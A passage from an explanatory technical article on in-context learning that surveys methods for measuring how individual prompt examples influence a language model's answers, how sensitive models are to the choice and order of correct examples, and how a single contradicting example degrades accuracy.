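Kumano also tested six-layer softmax transformers on pairs of image classes that hadn't appeared in training. On Caltech-256, a collection of photographs of objects, adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked queries from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered accuracy on clean ones from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy fell further, from 77.4% to 67.0%. This training doesn't protect against a bad demonstration. Kumano constructs a linear transformer to show that the best robust accuracy is achievable, but its prediction is still linear in the labels, so a single extreme label in the prompt could decide the answer.

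## How is the influence of each example measured?

In a one-layer linear transformer, anyone who knows the weights can calculate how much one example's label changes the answer. Nobody has such a formula for a large language model, so researchers either change the examples and observe how the answer changes, or analyse a simpler model in its place.

### Removing one example and rerunning

The direct method, called leave-one-out, is to run the prompt with and without one example and compare the results. Testing each of eight examples this way requires eight extra runs per query, which takes little compute. An experimenter can instead replace the example, for instance by flipping its label, which keeps the prompt the same length.

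A comparison of final answers can miss an effect, because a model may give the same answer with less confidence. *AttriBoT* (2024), which scores pieces of text in a prompt, therefore compares probabilities:

score of i = log p(response | everything) − log p(response | everything except i).

If deleting an example lowers the probability of the response "urgent" from 90% to 60%, the example's score is log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41.

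This score measures how much an example influences the response, whether or not the response is right, so an example that leads the model to a wrong answer also gets a high score. Qiu and colleagues instead define utility, which is the average error without the example minus the average error with it, over the queries that matter. Utility is positive for helpful examples and negative for harmful ones, while an influential example changes the result a lot in either direction. In the manager's set of 4, 5, 5, 6 and 50 sentences, deleting the 50 moves the mean from 14 to the intended 5, so that example is influential and harmful. Deleting one of the fives moves the mean to 16.25, further from the intended 5, so that example is helpful but less influential.

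Approximations are mainly useful for long prompts and large collections, where the amount of computation becomes a problem. A prompt with 4,096 examples needs 4,096 extra runs per query, and there are about 15 quadrillion ways to choose eight examples from 400 candidates.

### The influence-function shortcut

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the influence function from robust statistics to machine learning. They consider a model whose parameters θ minimise the average loss L over n training examples. If one example z gets a small extra weight ε, the parameters move at the rate

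dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ).

The gradient ∇L(z, θ) is the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest. The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the average loss and describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Removing z changes its weight by −1/n, so the estimated change in the parameters is (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z, θ). Multiplying this by the gradient of the loss on a query estimates how the removal changes the loss on that query, without retraining.

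Koh and Liang checked the estimates on a classifier of handwritten digits trained on 55,000 images. For the 500 images with the largest estimated influence, the estimates closely matched the effect of removing each image and retraining. They also found that a correctly labelled image of a 7 made the model less likely to recognise another 7, because the two looked so different.

With only four examples, removing one is no longer a tiny change in weight, so the estimate can be far off.

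### The exact answer for ridge regression

Ridge regression has an exact formula for removal, which makes the size of this error clear. The method picks the coefficients b that minimise Σ(yⱼ − xⱼ·b)² + λ|b|². They satisfy

Ab = Σ xⱼyⱼ, where A = Σ xⱼxⱼᵀ + λI.

Without example i, the new coefficients b′ satisfy (A − xᵢxᵢᵀ)b′ = Σ xⱼyⱼ − xᵢyᵢ. Subtracting the first equation from this one gives

A(b′ − b) = −xᵢe′, where e′ = yᵢ − xᵢ·b′.

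Here e′ is the error on example i of a fit that never saw it. The ordinary residual, eᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢ·b, comes from the fit that did see it. Multiplying both sides by xᵢᵀA⁻¹ gives eᵢ − e′ = −hᵢe′, where hᵢ = xᵢᵀA⁻¹xᵢ, so e′ = eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ). The exact change is therefore

b′ − b = −A⁻¹xᵢeᵢ / (1 − hᵢ).

The number hᵢ is the example's leverage on its own prediction, or how much the fit at xᵢ rises when yᵢ rises by one. An example with high leverage pulls the fit towards its own label, which makes its own error look much smaller than it is. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the influence function leaves out the division by 1 − hᵢ and so understates the effect of removing an example.

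Without a penalty, the leverages of the n examples add up to the number of coefficients, d, so their mean is d/n. A straight line has two coefficients, a slope and an intercept. For a line fitted to four examples, the mean leverage is one half, and at that leverage the influence function understates the change by a factor of two. With a thousand examples, the mean is 0.002 and the error hardly matters.

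Suppose someone teaches doubling with the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 but writes "3 gives 9". The best-fitting line then gives 11 for the query 4, instead of the correct 8.

| Example | Leverage | Residual | Estimated change if removed | Actual change if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 gives 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| 1 gives 2 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 gives 4 | 0.3 | −1.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 3 gives 9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −3.0 |

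The corrupted label is 3 too high, but its residual is only 0.9, and the correct example "2 gives 4" has the largest residual. The influence function understates the effect of the corrupted example by a factor of more than three. It also ranks "2 gives 4" above "0 gives 0", although removing "0 gives 0" changes the answer more. Hu and colleagues prove that in linear regression such errors can make the method rank the wrong example as the most influential.

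*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) extends the correction to other models, such as logistic regression. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested it on five classification tasks with images, text and sound, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. The uncorrected estimates were usually too small, while the corrected ones closely matched the results of refitting. In another test, they planted a mislabelled picture of a car in a training set of cars and trucks. The corrected estimate was much closer to the picture's true effect than the uncorrected one.

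### Estimating influence from random prompts

Neither formula applies directly to a prompt, because the model's parameters stay the same whatever examples it reads. Nguyen and Wong (2023), in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, instead measure influence using only the model's answers. They took 400 candidate examples for each task, drew many random prompts from them and measured each prompt's accuracy on 200 validation queries. The influence of an example is the average accuracy of the prompts that include it minus the average accuracy of those that don't. Because this averages over many combinations of other examples, it can differ from the example's effect in any particular prompt.

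Nguyen and Wong compared this method with several others on nine language tasks. The others included choosing examples at random, choosing those most similar to the validation queries, and keeping the best of the random prompts. Among seven methods, influence had an average rank of about 3.0, against 3.6 for the best random prompt and 4.4 for random choice.

The difference in accuracy between the top and bottom fifths of the examples reached 16.3 percentage points in an extreme case, LLaMA-13B on a set of science questions. The median across the 36 combinations of model and task reported in detail was about 2 points, and in six combinations the supposedly worst examples did better than the supposedly best ones. The method worked best with eight or more examples in the prompt, and with very few it sometimes did worse than the alternatives.

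Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Is Not Useful*, used a similar method on a simulated robot that reads demonstrations without retraining. For each task, they drew 60 random sets of five from 20 demonstrations. They ran the robot ten times with each set and used ridge regression to estimate how much each demonstration contributed to success. In new starting positions, the robot succeeded 66.4% of the time with the five highest-scoring demonstrations and 43.8% with the five lowest. Choosing the five that looked most like the scene gave 55.7%, about the same as the 55.5% from random choice.

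The individual scores were very noisy, though. When Li, Zhao and colleagues computed them separately from two halves of the starting positions, the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.14. A ranking this noisy can still separate a good group of five from a bad one, but it is little use for judging any single demonstration. Scoring also took 600 runs per task, while trying ten sets and keeping the best achieved two-thirds of the improvement with 100 runs.

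### Using a simpler model as a stand-in

A faster approach is to fit a small model to the language model's internal vectors and apply the influence formula to the small model. In *In-Context Learning Demonstration Selection via Influence Analysis*, M.S., Van and Wu (2024) use Llama-2-7B to turn each candidate example into a vector. They then train a small classifier on these vectors, calculate each example's influence on the classifier's validation loss, and put the most helpful examples from each class in the prompt. In one comparison on judging whether sentences are grammatical, their method took 10 minutes and Nguyen and Wong's took 3.5 hours.

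M.S. and colleagues tested prompts of 8, 16 and 32 examples on three tasks and four language models. Their method usually beat both random choice and choice by similarity, with a statistically significant difference in 20 of 24 comparisons. With eight examples and Llama-2-70B, accuracy on the grammar task was 79.7%, against 74.8% for random choice and 78.9% for similarity. But the small classifier alone scored 82.8% on the same task, more than any of the prompted language models. On a second task, judging whether one text implies another, the classifier scored only 57.8%, not far above chance, yet the examples it picked still did slightly better than random ones with Llama-2-70B. The classifier's scores for the examples may therefore identify generally useful ones without showing how the language model uses them.

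Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *DETAIL*, build their stand-in from the prompt itself. The idea comes from the theory that transformers carry out something like a regression on their examples. The method has three steps:

1. Run the prompt once and record a vector from a middle layer for each example, taken just before its label.
2. Fit a ridge regression that predicts the labels from these vectors.
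3. Apply the influence formula to this regression.

This gives two kinds of score. The first estimates an example's effect on the query. The second, self-influence, estimates the example's effect on the prediction of its own label. High self-influence suggests that the rest of the prompt doesn't support that label.

In prompts of 20 examples with four flipped labels, ranking by self-influence found the bad examples much faster than leave-one-out, which did little better than random checking. That may be because leave-one-out measured how far an example moved the answer to one query, and a wrong label can leave that answer unchanged. In another test, Zhou and colleagues used the scores to drop ten examples from prompts of 20. On a task of separating subjective from objective sentences, accuracy was 74.7%, against 65.4% when they dropped ten at random. When they used scores computed on Vicuna-7B,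 a small open model, to choose examples for GPT-3.5, accuracy across four tasks was on average 17.9 points higher than with random removal.

These scores are useful for ranking the examples, but their sizes don't measure how much the answer would change. The regression has 20 examples and up to 1,000 dimensions, so the leverages can be close to 1, where the first-order formula is least accurate.

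Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026), in *TICDA*, use the same approach for tabular models, transformers that read labelled rows of a table and predict the label of a new row. With mᵢ for the vector of row i, rᵢ for its residual and A for the ridge matrix built from these vectors, the influence of row i on query q is

(m_qᵀA⁻¹mᵢ)(r_q·rᵢ).

The first factor measures how strongly the row's label affects the prediction for the query. The second shows whether the errors on the row and the query are in the same direction. For self-influence, the query is the row itself, so the formula becomes the row's leverage times its squared residual. For query-influence, Benihaddadene and colleagues average the score over a set of validation queries.

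Tests of the method covered 38 datasets, with up to 4,096 rows in the prompt, 20% of them mislabelled. On one model, TabICLv2, self-influence ranked a random mislabelled row above a random correct one 89% of the time, compared with 80% for leave-one-out and 37% for DETAIL. On the other model, TabDPT, leave-one-out did slightly better than self-influence (90% against 88%) but took at least a hundred times as long. Query-influence was more useful for deciding which rows to drop. When 40% of the labels were wrong, using it to drop up to half the rows raised accuracy above that of the full prompt.

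DETAIL's formula may explain its poor result. Benihaddadene and colleagues show that the formula counts the whole ridge penalty as part of each example's loss, so it estimates the effect of removing the example and the penalty together. The comparison also tested DETAIL in a setting very different from the short language prompts it was designed for.

TICDA has the opposite limitation. It assumes that removing one row leaves the model's vectors for all the other rows unchanged. Benihaddadene and colleagues found that the vectors changed by about 0.5% with 4,096 rows and 3% with 512, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rows. At that rate, the assumption would fail completely for a prompt with eight examples, but leave-one-out needs only eight extra runs for a prompt that small.

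### What a single score misses

A score for one query may not hold for another. In the doubling set with "3 gives 9", the correct example "2 gives 4" is helpful for the query 4, because removing it raises the line's answer from 11 to 11.9, further from the correct 8. The same example is harmful for the query 0, because removing it moves the answer from −0.6 to −0.4, closer to the correct 0.

An example's score can also depend on the model and the order of the prompt. Nguyen and Wong compared the most helpful and most harmful examples across seven models and found that at most four were common to all seven models on any task. They also tried all 24 orders of four-example prompts on OPT-6.7B and found that the same examples had more influence near the end. Zhou and colleagues found that a mislabelled example among 20 did more harm in the middle of the prompt than at either end. Deleting an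 example also moves the later ones forward, so leave-one-out combines the effect of the example with the effect of moving the others.

Two bad examples can also hide each other, which statisticians call masking. Suppose the doubling set contains "3 gives 9" twice. The line then gives 11.5 for the query 4. Removing both copies lowers this to 8, but removing only one lowers it to 11.0, because the other still pulls the line up. Removing the correct example "0 gives 0" changes the answer more, raising it to 12.4, so an experimenter who removes one example at a time and looks for the largest effect would suspect a correct example.

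Hu and colleagues give a formula for this case. If an example has c identical copies, each with leverage h, removing them all has

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. Here h is about 0.41, so removing both copies has 6.7 times the effect of removing one. Correcting each score for leverage doesn't solve this, because adding up two accurate single scores still gives only twice the effect. The opposite can happen too, when removing two examples changes the answer less than removing one of them.

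One remedy, dating back to 1980, is to remove the most influential example, refit the model and repeat. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) compared this procedure with several faster or more elaborate ones for linear regression, and it was the only one that passed all the tests. In the doubling set, it works if the experimenter already suspects that 11.5 is too high and looks for removals that lower it. It can fail when the first step has no visible effect, as Si and Zhang's greedy search did. Huang and colleagues mention a study of 16,500 households where checking every possible group of 16 would take more than 10⁴⁶ years at one second each. With eight examples, testing every removal of up to three takes only 92 extra runs per query (8 single examples, 28 pairs and 56 groups of three).

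## How much do language models change with the choice and order of correct examples?

A language model's answers can change with the choice or order of the examples in its prompt, even when every example is correct. A landlord who has twenty correctly sorted messages can choose and order five of them for a prompt in about 1.9 million ways. All of these prompts are meant to teach the same task, so ideally the model would sort a new message the same way after any of them.

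### Early findings

According to *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Zhao and colleagues found in 2021 that reordering the same examples could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. In 2022, Lu and colleagues found that a good order could bring a model close to the best results then known, while a bad order of the same examples left it near chance. Order typically has a much smaller effect on most newer models, but it still matters.

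In 2022, Liu and colleagues reported that models do better with examples that resemble the query. Later tests show that this depends on the task. In *Delta-KNN*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B to detect Alzheimer's disease from people's descriptions of a picture, using four examples. Choosing similar examples gave lower accuracy than choosing at random on two of three datasets (70.1% against 75.7%, and 71.0% against 73.1%). In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that similar examples helped models sort bank customers' questions. But they gave worse results than dissimilar or unselected examples on detective stories, number theory and geometry, where two problems can look alike and need different methods.

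In 2022, Min and colleagues found that replacing the correct labels with random ones often reduced accuracy only modestly, according to *When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026). This suggested that examples help partly by showing a model the format and the possible labels. Later work found that larger models do learn new labelling rules from a prompt, so the labels in the prompt matter more for them. In 2023, Chang and Jia showed that drawing prompts from a carefully chosen subset of examples made accuracy more stable, but this doesn't address how to order the examples.

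### Separating order from choice

A new set of examples normally arrives in a new order too, so a simple comparison of prompts mixes the two effects. Li, Wang and colleagues separated them with a grid. For each task they built ten sets of correct examples, sorted each set in a standard way (by label and then alphabetically, or just alphabetically if there were no labels), and applied the same ten shuffles to every set. They then measured accuracy on 500 questions for each of the 100 combinations. If aᵢⱼ is the accuracy with set i and shuffle j, and SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average, then

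order sensitivity = average over sets i of SD(aᵢ,₁, …, aᵢ,₁₀),

selection sensitivity = average over shuffles j of SD(a₁,ⱼ, …, a₁₀,ⱼ).

The tests covered 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and GPT-5-nano, the smallest version of GPT-5. The tasks included sorting news articles and encyclopedia entries, answering multiple-choice questions and solving maths problems, with 8 to 28 examples per prompt. On average, sensitivity to the order of the examples was 1.97 percentage points and sensitivity to their selection was 2.25. Two points equal ten of the 500 questions. Sensitivity to selection was 9% higher than sensitivity to order on the classification and multiple-choice tasks, and 46% higher on the maths problems.

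| Model | Order sensitivity (points) | Selection sensitivity (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Larger models were generally a little steadier, but some effects were much larger than the averages. Most of the Llama model's sensitivity came from two of the seven tasks. The worse of the two was sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, where the model's order sensitivity was 8.8 points. Its accuracy on that task was 32.6% in an average order and 64.3% in the best of 128 orders, a gap close in size to those in the early findings.

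The two measures also overlap. A prompt can do well because its set of examples is good, because its order works well for any set, or because that order suits that set. The last effect adds to both measures. If the fit between order and set had a spread of 2.0 points, the sets themselves had a spread of 1.1, and order had no general effect, the measures would be 2.0 and 2.3, almost exactly the averages in the study. The results therefore don't show that some orders are good in general.

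Good orders didn't transfer from one collection of maths problems to another. The best order for one collection gave an average accuracy of 14.5% on a second, where a random order gave 14.8% and the second collection's own best order gave 18.8%. Finding a good order for a particular task was easier. For classification, trying 16 to 32 orders on about 250 separate labelled questions was enough to reach 98% of the best order's accuracy, though someone who teaches with a handful of examples rarely has 250 more.

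*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traces order effects to particular attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Some heads favour examples near the query, and others, which the paper calls brakes, counteract them. When the experimenters disabled 24 of the brakes, the model preferred whichever label came last. With the brakes working, reordering twelve examples left the average result unchanged, but it changed the odds between labels by a factor of more than 2.7 on half of the individual prompts.

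### When correct examples lower accuracy

Qiu and colleagues studied what happens when correct examples no longer resemble the queries. They distinguish an example's correctness from its utility, which is how much it reduces average error. An example (xᵢ, yᵢ) is correct if yᵢ = g(xᵢ), where g is the rule that defines the task. Anyone who knows the rule can check each example's correctness separately, but an example's utility also depends on the other examples, the queries and the model.

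The main experiment used short film reviews labelled positive or negative. Qiu and colleagues edited some examples to reverse their meaning, and updated the labels to match. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" is positive, but changing "can" to "can't" makes it negative, so the new label is correct. Every prompt stated the task in words and gave 32 examples. The researchers altered 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the examples, drew 100 random versions of each condition, and tested the models on unaltered reviews.

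As a control, they replaced examples with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east," which disrupt the prompt without adding reversed sentences. The table gives average accuracy in percent for five of the 15 models.

| Model | No examples | None altered | 25% altered | 50% altered | All altered | All neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
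| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 98.4 | 96.6 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Gemma-4-2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

With all 32 examples altered, 12 of the 15 models did worse than with no examples, seven of them by more than a point. The two Llama models in the table already did worse than with no examples when half were altered. The neutral sentences usually did much less harm, so confusion about the task can't explain most of the loss. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the models learned the reversal as part of the rule and applied it to ordinary reviews.

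A second test supports this explanation, at least for most models. Altered examples usually became helpful when the queries were altered in the same way. Qwen2.5-32B classified 79.1% of the altered reviews correctly without examples, 37.3% with 32 ordinary examples, and 99.2% with 32 altered ones. When only a quarter of the examples were altered, its accuracy was 85.2% on altered reviews and stayed at 100% on ordinary ones. Two of the smallest models, Gemma-4-2B and Qwen3.5-2B, got worse as the share of altered examples grew, even on matching queries.

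To describe how much the altered examples count, the paper uses m, the share of the model's total weight that falls on them. Removing an altered example of weight w changes this share from m to

(m − w)/(1 − w),

which is smaller. If errors on ordinary queries rise with m, removing the example reduces them, so the example is harmful however correct it is. With eight equally weighted examples, one of them altered, m is 1/8. If the altered one comes last and the model gives it half the total weight, m is 1/2. Qiu and colleagues present this as an explanatory abstraction, and they didn't measure the weights.

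The most harmful position for altered examples differed between models. With 28 of the 32 examples altered, Llama-2-7B did worst when the altered ones were nearest the query (58.1%, against 72.9% for random positions). Llama-3.1-8B did worst when they came first (85.2%, against 88.5%). When only a few examples were altered, those that looked less like the originals did less harm, perhaps because a model can discount them more easily.

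The logic test used eight examples, each with a worked solution, which is closer to the size of an ordinary prompt. The researchers added distracting facts to the examples and shuffled the given statements, but left the solutions and answers unchanged. On the hardest problems, altering two of the eight examples lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 74.5% to 71.1%, and altering all eight lowered it to 67.6%, still well above the 56.5% it scored without examples. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, just below the 53.0% it scored without examples. The accuracy of the largest recent models changed by less than two points.

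In the arithmetic test, the altered examples contained irrelevant numbers, such as the weight of some marbles when the question was how many there were. The test used only the older Llama-2 models, with 16 examples per prompt. On the complex problems, altering all the examples cut the smallest model's accuracy from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the two larger models improved slightly. On the simple problems, the largest model fell from 73.5% to 67.1% and the middle one improved, so larger models were not always less affected by the altered examples. The test didn't include prompts without examples, so these results can't show whether the altered examples were worse than none.

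These experiments altered at least two of eight examples in the logic test and at least eight of 32 in the review test, so none measured the effect of altering just one. In the review test, altering a quarter of the examples lowered scores by at most 1.5 points on average. If harm grows with the share altered, one atypical example in eight should usually lower scores by less than that on a task like sorting reviews. This is an extrapolation, and it could fail if that one example has an unusually large influence on the model.

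### Examples left over from an earlier task

In a long conversation, correct examples from an earlier task may still be in the prompt when a new task begins, and they are misleading for the new task. Rød and colleagues studied this with 12-layer transformers trained from scratch on two kinds of rule, linear and quadratic, each with two unknown coefficients. They gave a network up to 20 examples of one kind of rule, then up to 20 of the other, and asked it to predict a value for the second, running 1,000 trials for each combination.

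More examples of the old, linear rule increased the error, and more examples of the new, quadratic rule reduced it, with each addition helping less than the one before. When the network had seen few quadratic examples, the first few linear ones caused most of the increase. Without any linear examples, three or more quadratic ones were enough to make the error almost zero. Oddly, with only one or two quadratic examples, adding a few linear ones could instead lower the error, possibly because they steered the network towards smaller coefficients.

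Training made a large difference. Networks that learned linear rules first and quadratic rules second recovered fastest when the prompt switched from linear to quadratic, but did noticeably worse in the other direction. Networks that saw both kinds in random order throughout training recovered least. None of the networks had seen a switch within a prompt during training. A learner also should not necessarily follow the newer examples. Someone who saw ten linear examples and then three quadratic ones, with no sign that the task had changed, might reasonably treat the last three as mistakes. A person writing a prompt could remove this ambiguity by stating clearly that a new task has begun.

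These were small networks on artificial tasks, and Rød and colleagues caution against reading the numbers as estimates for large language models.

### Do examples still help the strongest models?

On many standard tests, current models need examples much less than GPT-3 did. Several models in the film review study scored 100% without any. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) compared prompts with and without worked examples on two collections of maths problems. Better examples usually beat the standard set of eight, but they gave strong models little or no gain over no examples.

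Chung and colleagues found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, improved as the number of worked solutions grew to 128, while models without this ability often became unstable or got worse. On geometry problems, the accuracy of Qwen3-14B rose from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128. With reasoning switched off, the model scored 65.8% with the same 128 examples. People usually write far fewer examples, and the gain from three or five may be much smaller.

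Chung and colleagues tried five random orders of each set of examples. On reasoning tasks, the spread in accuracy between orders grew as they added examples, for both kinds of model. On classification tasks the spread was small, in line with earlier findings that it shrinks as prompts get longer. Their explanation is that a worked solution teaches a method, and that a model follows a series of methods better when each one leads gradually to the next. An ordering method based on this idea raised accuracy by up to 5.4 points on a maths task with 64 examples.

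Sensitivity has therefore shrunk in some respects but not in others. The largest versions of Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 were hardly affected by altered film reviews and were steady on the logic problems. But GPT-5-nano was more sensitive to order than most of the older open models that Li, Wang and colleagues tested. They didn't have the budget to test the full GPT-5 or any Claude model. Results for mid-sized open models are only a rough guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

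The laboratories' advice has changed along with the models. Anthropic used to recommend three to five examples and added "More examples = better performance". Its *Prompting best practices*, which covers Claude Fable 5.2, still calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure. It recommends relevant, varied examples so that the model doesn't pick up unintended patterns, and notes that worked examples also shape how Claude reasons. OpenAI has put less emphasis on examples for reasoning models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the company advised users of its early reasoning models to start without examples and add them as needed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends shorter prompts that describe the desired outcome. The company's *Prompt engineering* still explains how to teach with examples and recommends diverse inputs.

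Both companies also warn that newer models can react strongly to what is in the prompt. Anthropic told users of Claude 4 to be vigilant about their examples because the models pay close attention to details. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to information in its context, such as unclear or conflicting guidance in instruction files. This advice comes without published measurements, but it fits a change in what examples are for. A strong model can already solve a geometry problem, but it can't predict that a particular manager wants replies of five sentences, so an atypical 50-sentence reply among the examples might matter as much as ever. Tests that score models on maths problems or film reviews would not measure this.

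### Why a narrow range does not mean a high breakdown point

Most of these studies measure how much results vary across randomly drawn correct prompts. A breakdown point measures the smallest change that does serious damage, however unlikely that change is. A system can therefore vary little across random prompts and still have a low breakdown point. Suppose a manager's past replies have 4, 5 or 6 sentences, equally often, and a system takes the mean length of five chosen at random. The result has a standard deviation of about 0.37 sentences and always stays between 4 and 6, but the breakdown point is still only 1/5, as for any mean of five.

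Random sampling can also miss rare failures among correct prompts. Eight examples have 40,320 possible orders. If one order in a thousand is disastrous, a sample of ten random orders will miss all the bad ones 99% of the time, and a sample of 128 will miss them 88% of the time. A deliberate search might find a bad order quickly, just as Si and Zhang's chosen edits succeeded far more often than random ones.

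Individual answers can also change when average accuracy does not. A model can be 80% accurate with each of two orders of the same examples and still answer up to 40% of the queries differently, if it gets different queries wrong each time. A landlord therefore learns little from a stable average about whether reordering the examples would change the model's answer to one message about a gas leak.

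The breakdown point is the smallest share of replaced examples that can cause a failure, so any failure in a random test sets an upper limit on it. If failure means scoring worse than with no examples, Llama-2-7B sometimes failed on film reviews. It scored 96.4% without examples. When eight of its 32 examples were replaced with other correct ones, its accuracy over 100 draws averaged 98.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, a spread that wide is possible only if some draws fell below 96.4%. The breakdown point for those prompts is therefore 1/4 or less. It could be much lower, because Qiu and colleagues replaced examples at random and didn't look for the most damaging replacements.

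For a language model, the definition of a breakdown point also has to state whether an opponent may reorder the examples. If reordering alone changes an answer, the opponent doesn't need to replace any of them.

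## What do language models do when one example contradicts the rest?

Many of the models in the film review experiments could sort reviews correctly even without examples, and the examples they were given were all correct. To find out what one wrong example does, researchers need a task that a model can learn only from its examples. Difan Jiao, Di Wang and Lijie Hu designed two such tasks for *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, the study in which small models often adopted the rule behind a single corrupted example.

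### One wrong example against three or seven right ones

In the first task, operator induction, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model has to work out which. A prompt might contain 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8 and 9 ? 4 = 13, followed by the question 6 ? 3. The corrupted example uses a different operator, such as 7 ? 2 = 5. In the second task, invented words stand for colours and objects. If three phrases starting with "zandolex" describe purple things and a fourth describes a blue hat, the model should conclude that "zandolex" means purple.

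Without examples, the models answered 32% to 42% of the operator questions and 3% to 8% of the word questions correctly. The operator scores are about what guessing among three operators would give. The models therefore had to rely on the examples. The correct examples always outnumber the corrupted one, so they determine the right answer. In the operator prompt above, addition conflicts with one example and subtraction with three.

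Jiao and colleagues tested four open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Qwen3 family and two from Llama 3. They corrupted each position in the prompt in turn, with three random draws per position, and compared each result with that of the uncorrupted prompt. With four examples per prompt, this came to 720 comparisons on the operator task and 1,200 on the word task.

One corrupted example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by 58 points in the worst case, the operator task. A drop of 58 points means that at least 58% of the answers went from right to wrong, so the breakdown point for those queries was as low as possible. Accuracy still fell when there were seven correct examples and only one corrupted one.

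Most of the resulting errors on the operator task followed the corrupted operator (81% for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B). Both rates are clearly above the roughly 50% expected if a model picked at random between the two wrong operators.

Some of the Qwen3 losses may have a different cause. These models reasoned in writing before answering, and the experiment limited their output to 2,048 tokens (word fragments). If a contradiction made a model's reasoning run past that limit, the scoring program could treat the last number in the unfinished text as the answer.

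### How far this is from the Bayesian standard

By the odds formula for a yes-or-no label, a learner that expects 10% of examples to be wrong favours the right rule by 81 to 1 when three examples support it and one contradicts it. When seven support it and one contradicts it, the odds are about 530,000 to 1. The models in this experiment always produced their most probable next token, so a learner with those odds and no strong prior would have chosen the right operator every time.

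To explain the errors on prompts with seven correct examples and one wrong one, a prior would have to favour the wrong operator by more than 530,000 to 1. Such a prior would also outweigh four correct examples, which favour the right operator by only 6,561 to 1. Yet with four correct examples, the models answered 83% to 99% of the operator questions correctly. Prompts with a margin of one could mislead any learner, but the seven-to-one prompts contained enough evidence for the right answer, and the models failed to use it.

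### Where the choice goes wrong inside the network

Jiao and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal vectors, to detect whether a particular operator appeared anywhere in the examples. The probes found only the correct operator when all the examples were correct, but found both the correct and incorrect operators when one example was corrupted. The signal emerged mainly between about layers 5 and 20.

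In the probes' training data, an operator counted as present even if only one of four examples used it. The probes therefore show that the network detected the odd example. A careful person would notice it too, so this alone isn't a fault.

A second technique, the logit lens, shows at which layer the network starts to favour an answer. It applies the model's final output step to the vector from an earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of what the model would output if it stopped there. In this test, the model had to name the operator. Only the late layers favoured one operator over the other. In one set of readings with correct examples, the last layer gave the correct operator a probability of 0.53 and the rival zero. With one corrupted example, the probabilities were 0.39 and 0.22.

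The correct operator was still ahead, but only by about 1.8 to 1. For the learner that expects 10% errors, the odds would be 81 to 1. By the same formula, odds of 1.8 to 1 after three examples that support the operator and one that contradicts it correspond to an assumed error rate of about 43%, and at 50% the examples would carry no information.

Jiao and colleagues then looked for the attention heads behind the failure and described two kinds:

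- Vulnerability heads put a lot of weight on one position in the prompt, and their output changes sharply when the example there is corrupted. Most are in the early and middle layers.
- Susceptible heads contribute directly to the answer, and one corrupted example shifts their contribution away from the correct operator and towards the corrupted one. Most are in the late layers.

An independent study, *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), describes a similar process, in which earlier heads gather evidence from the examples and later heads apply it to the query.

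To test whether these heads contribute to the failure, the experimenters masked 5, 8 or 10 of them at a time, which removes their effect on the rest of the network. The table shows the largest relative gain in accuracy on corrupted operator prompts for each model and kind of head and, for comparison, the effect of masking ten random heads.

| Model | Accuracy with four correct examples | Best gain, vulnerability heads | Best gain, susceptible heads | Ten random heads |
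|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 84% | 8.5% | 10.3% | −4.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 99% | 1.9% | 1.9% | −4.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83% | 11.1% | 4.3% | −4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 4.6% | 2.0% | −4.9% |

A relative gain of 10% would raise an accuracy of 60% to 66%. Accuracy rose by more than 10% in only two of the 24 combinations of model, kind of head and number of heads, and the median gain was about 2%. Since masking random heads always lowered accuracy, the chosen heads seem to contribute to the failure. But the median gain is small compared with the average loss of 16 points, so most of that loss probably doesn't come from these heads.

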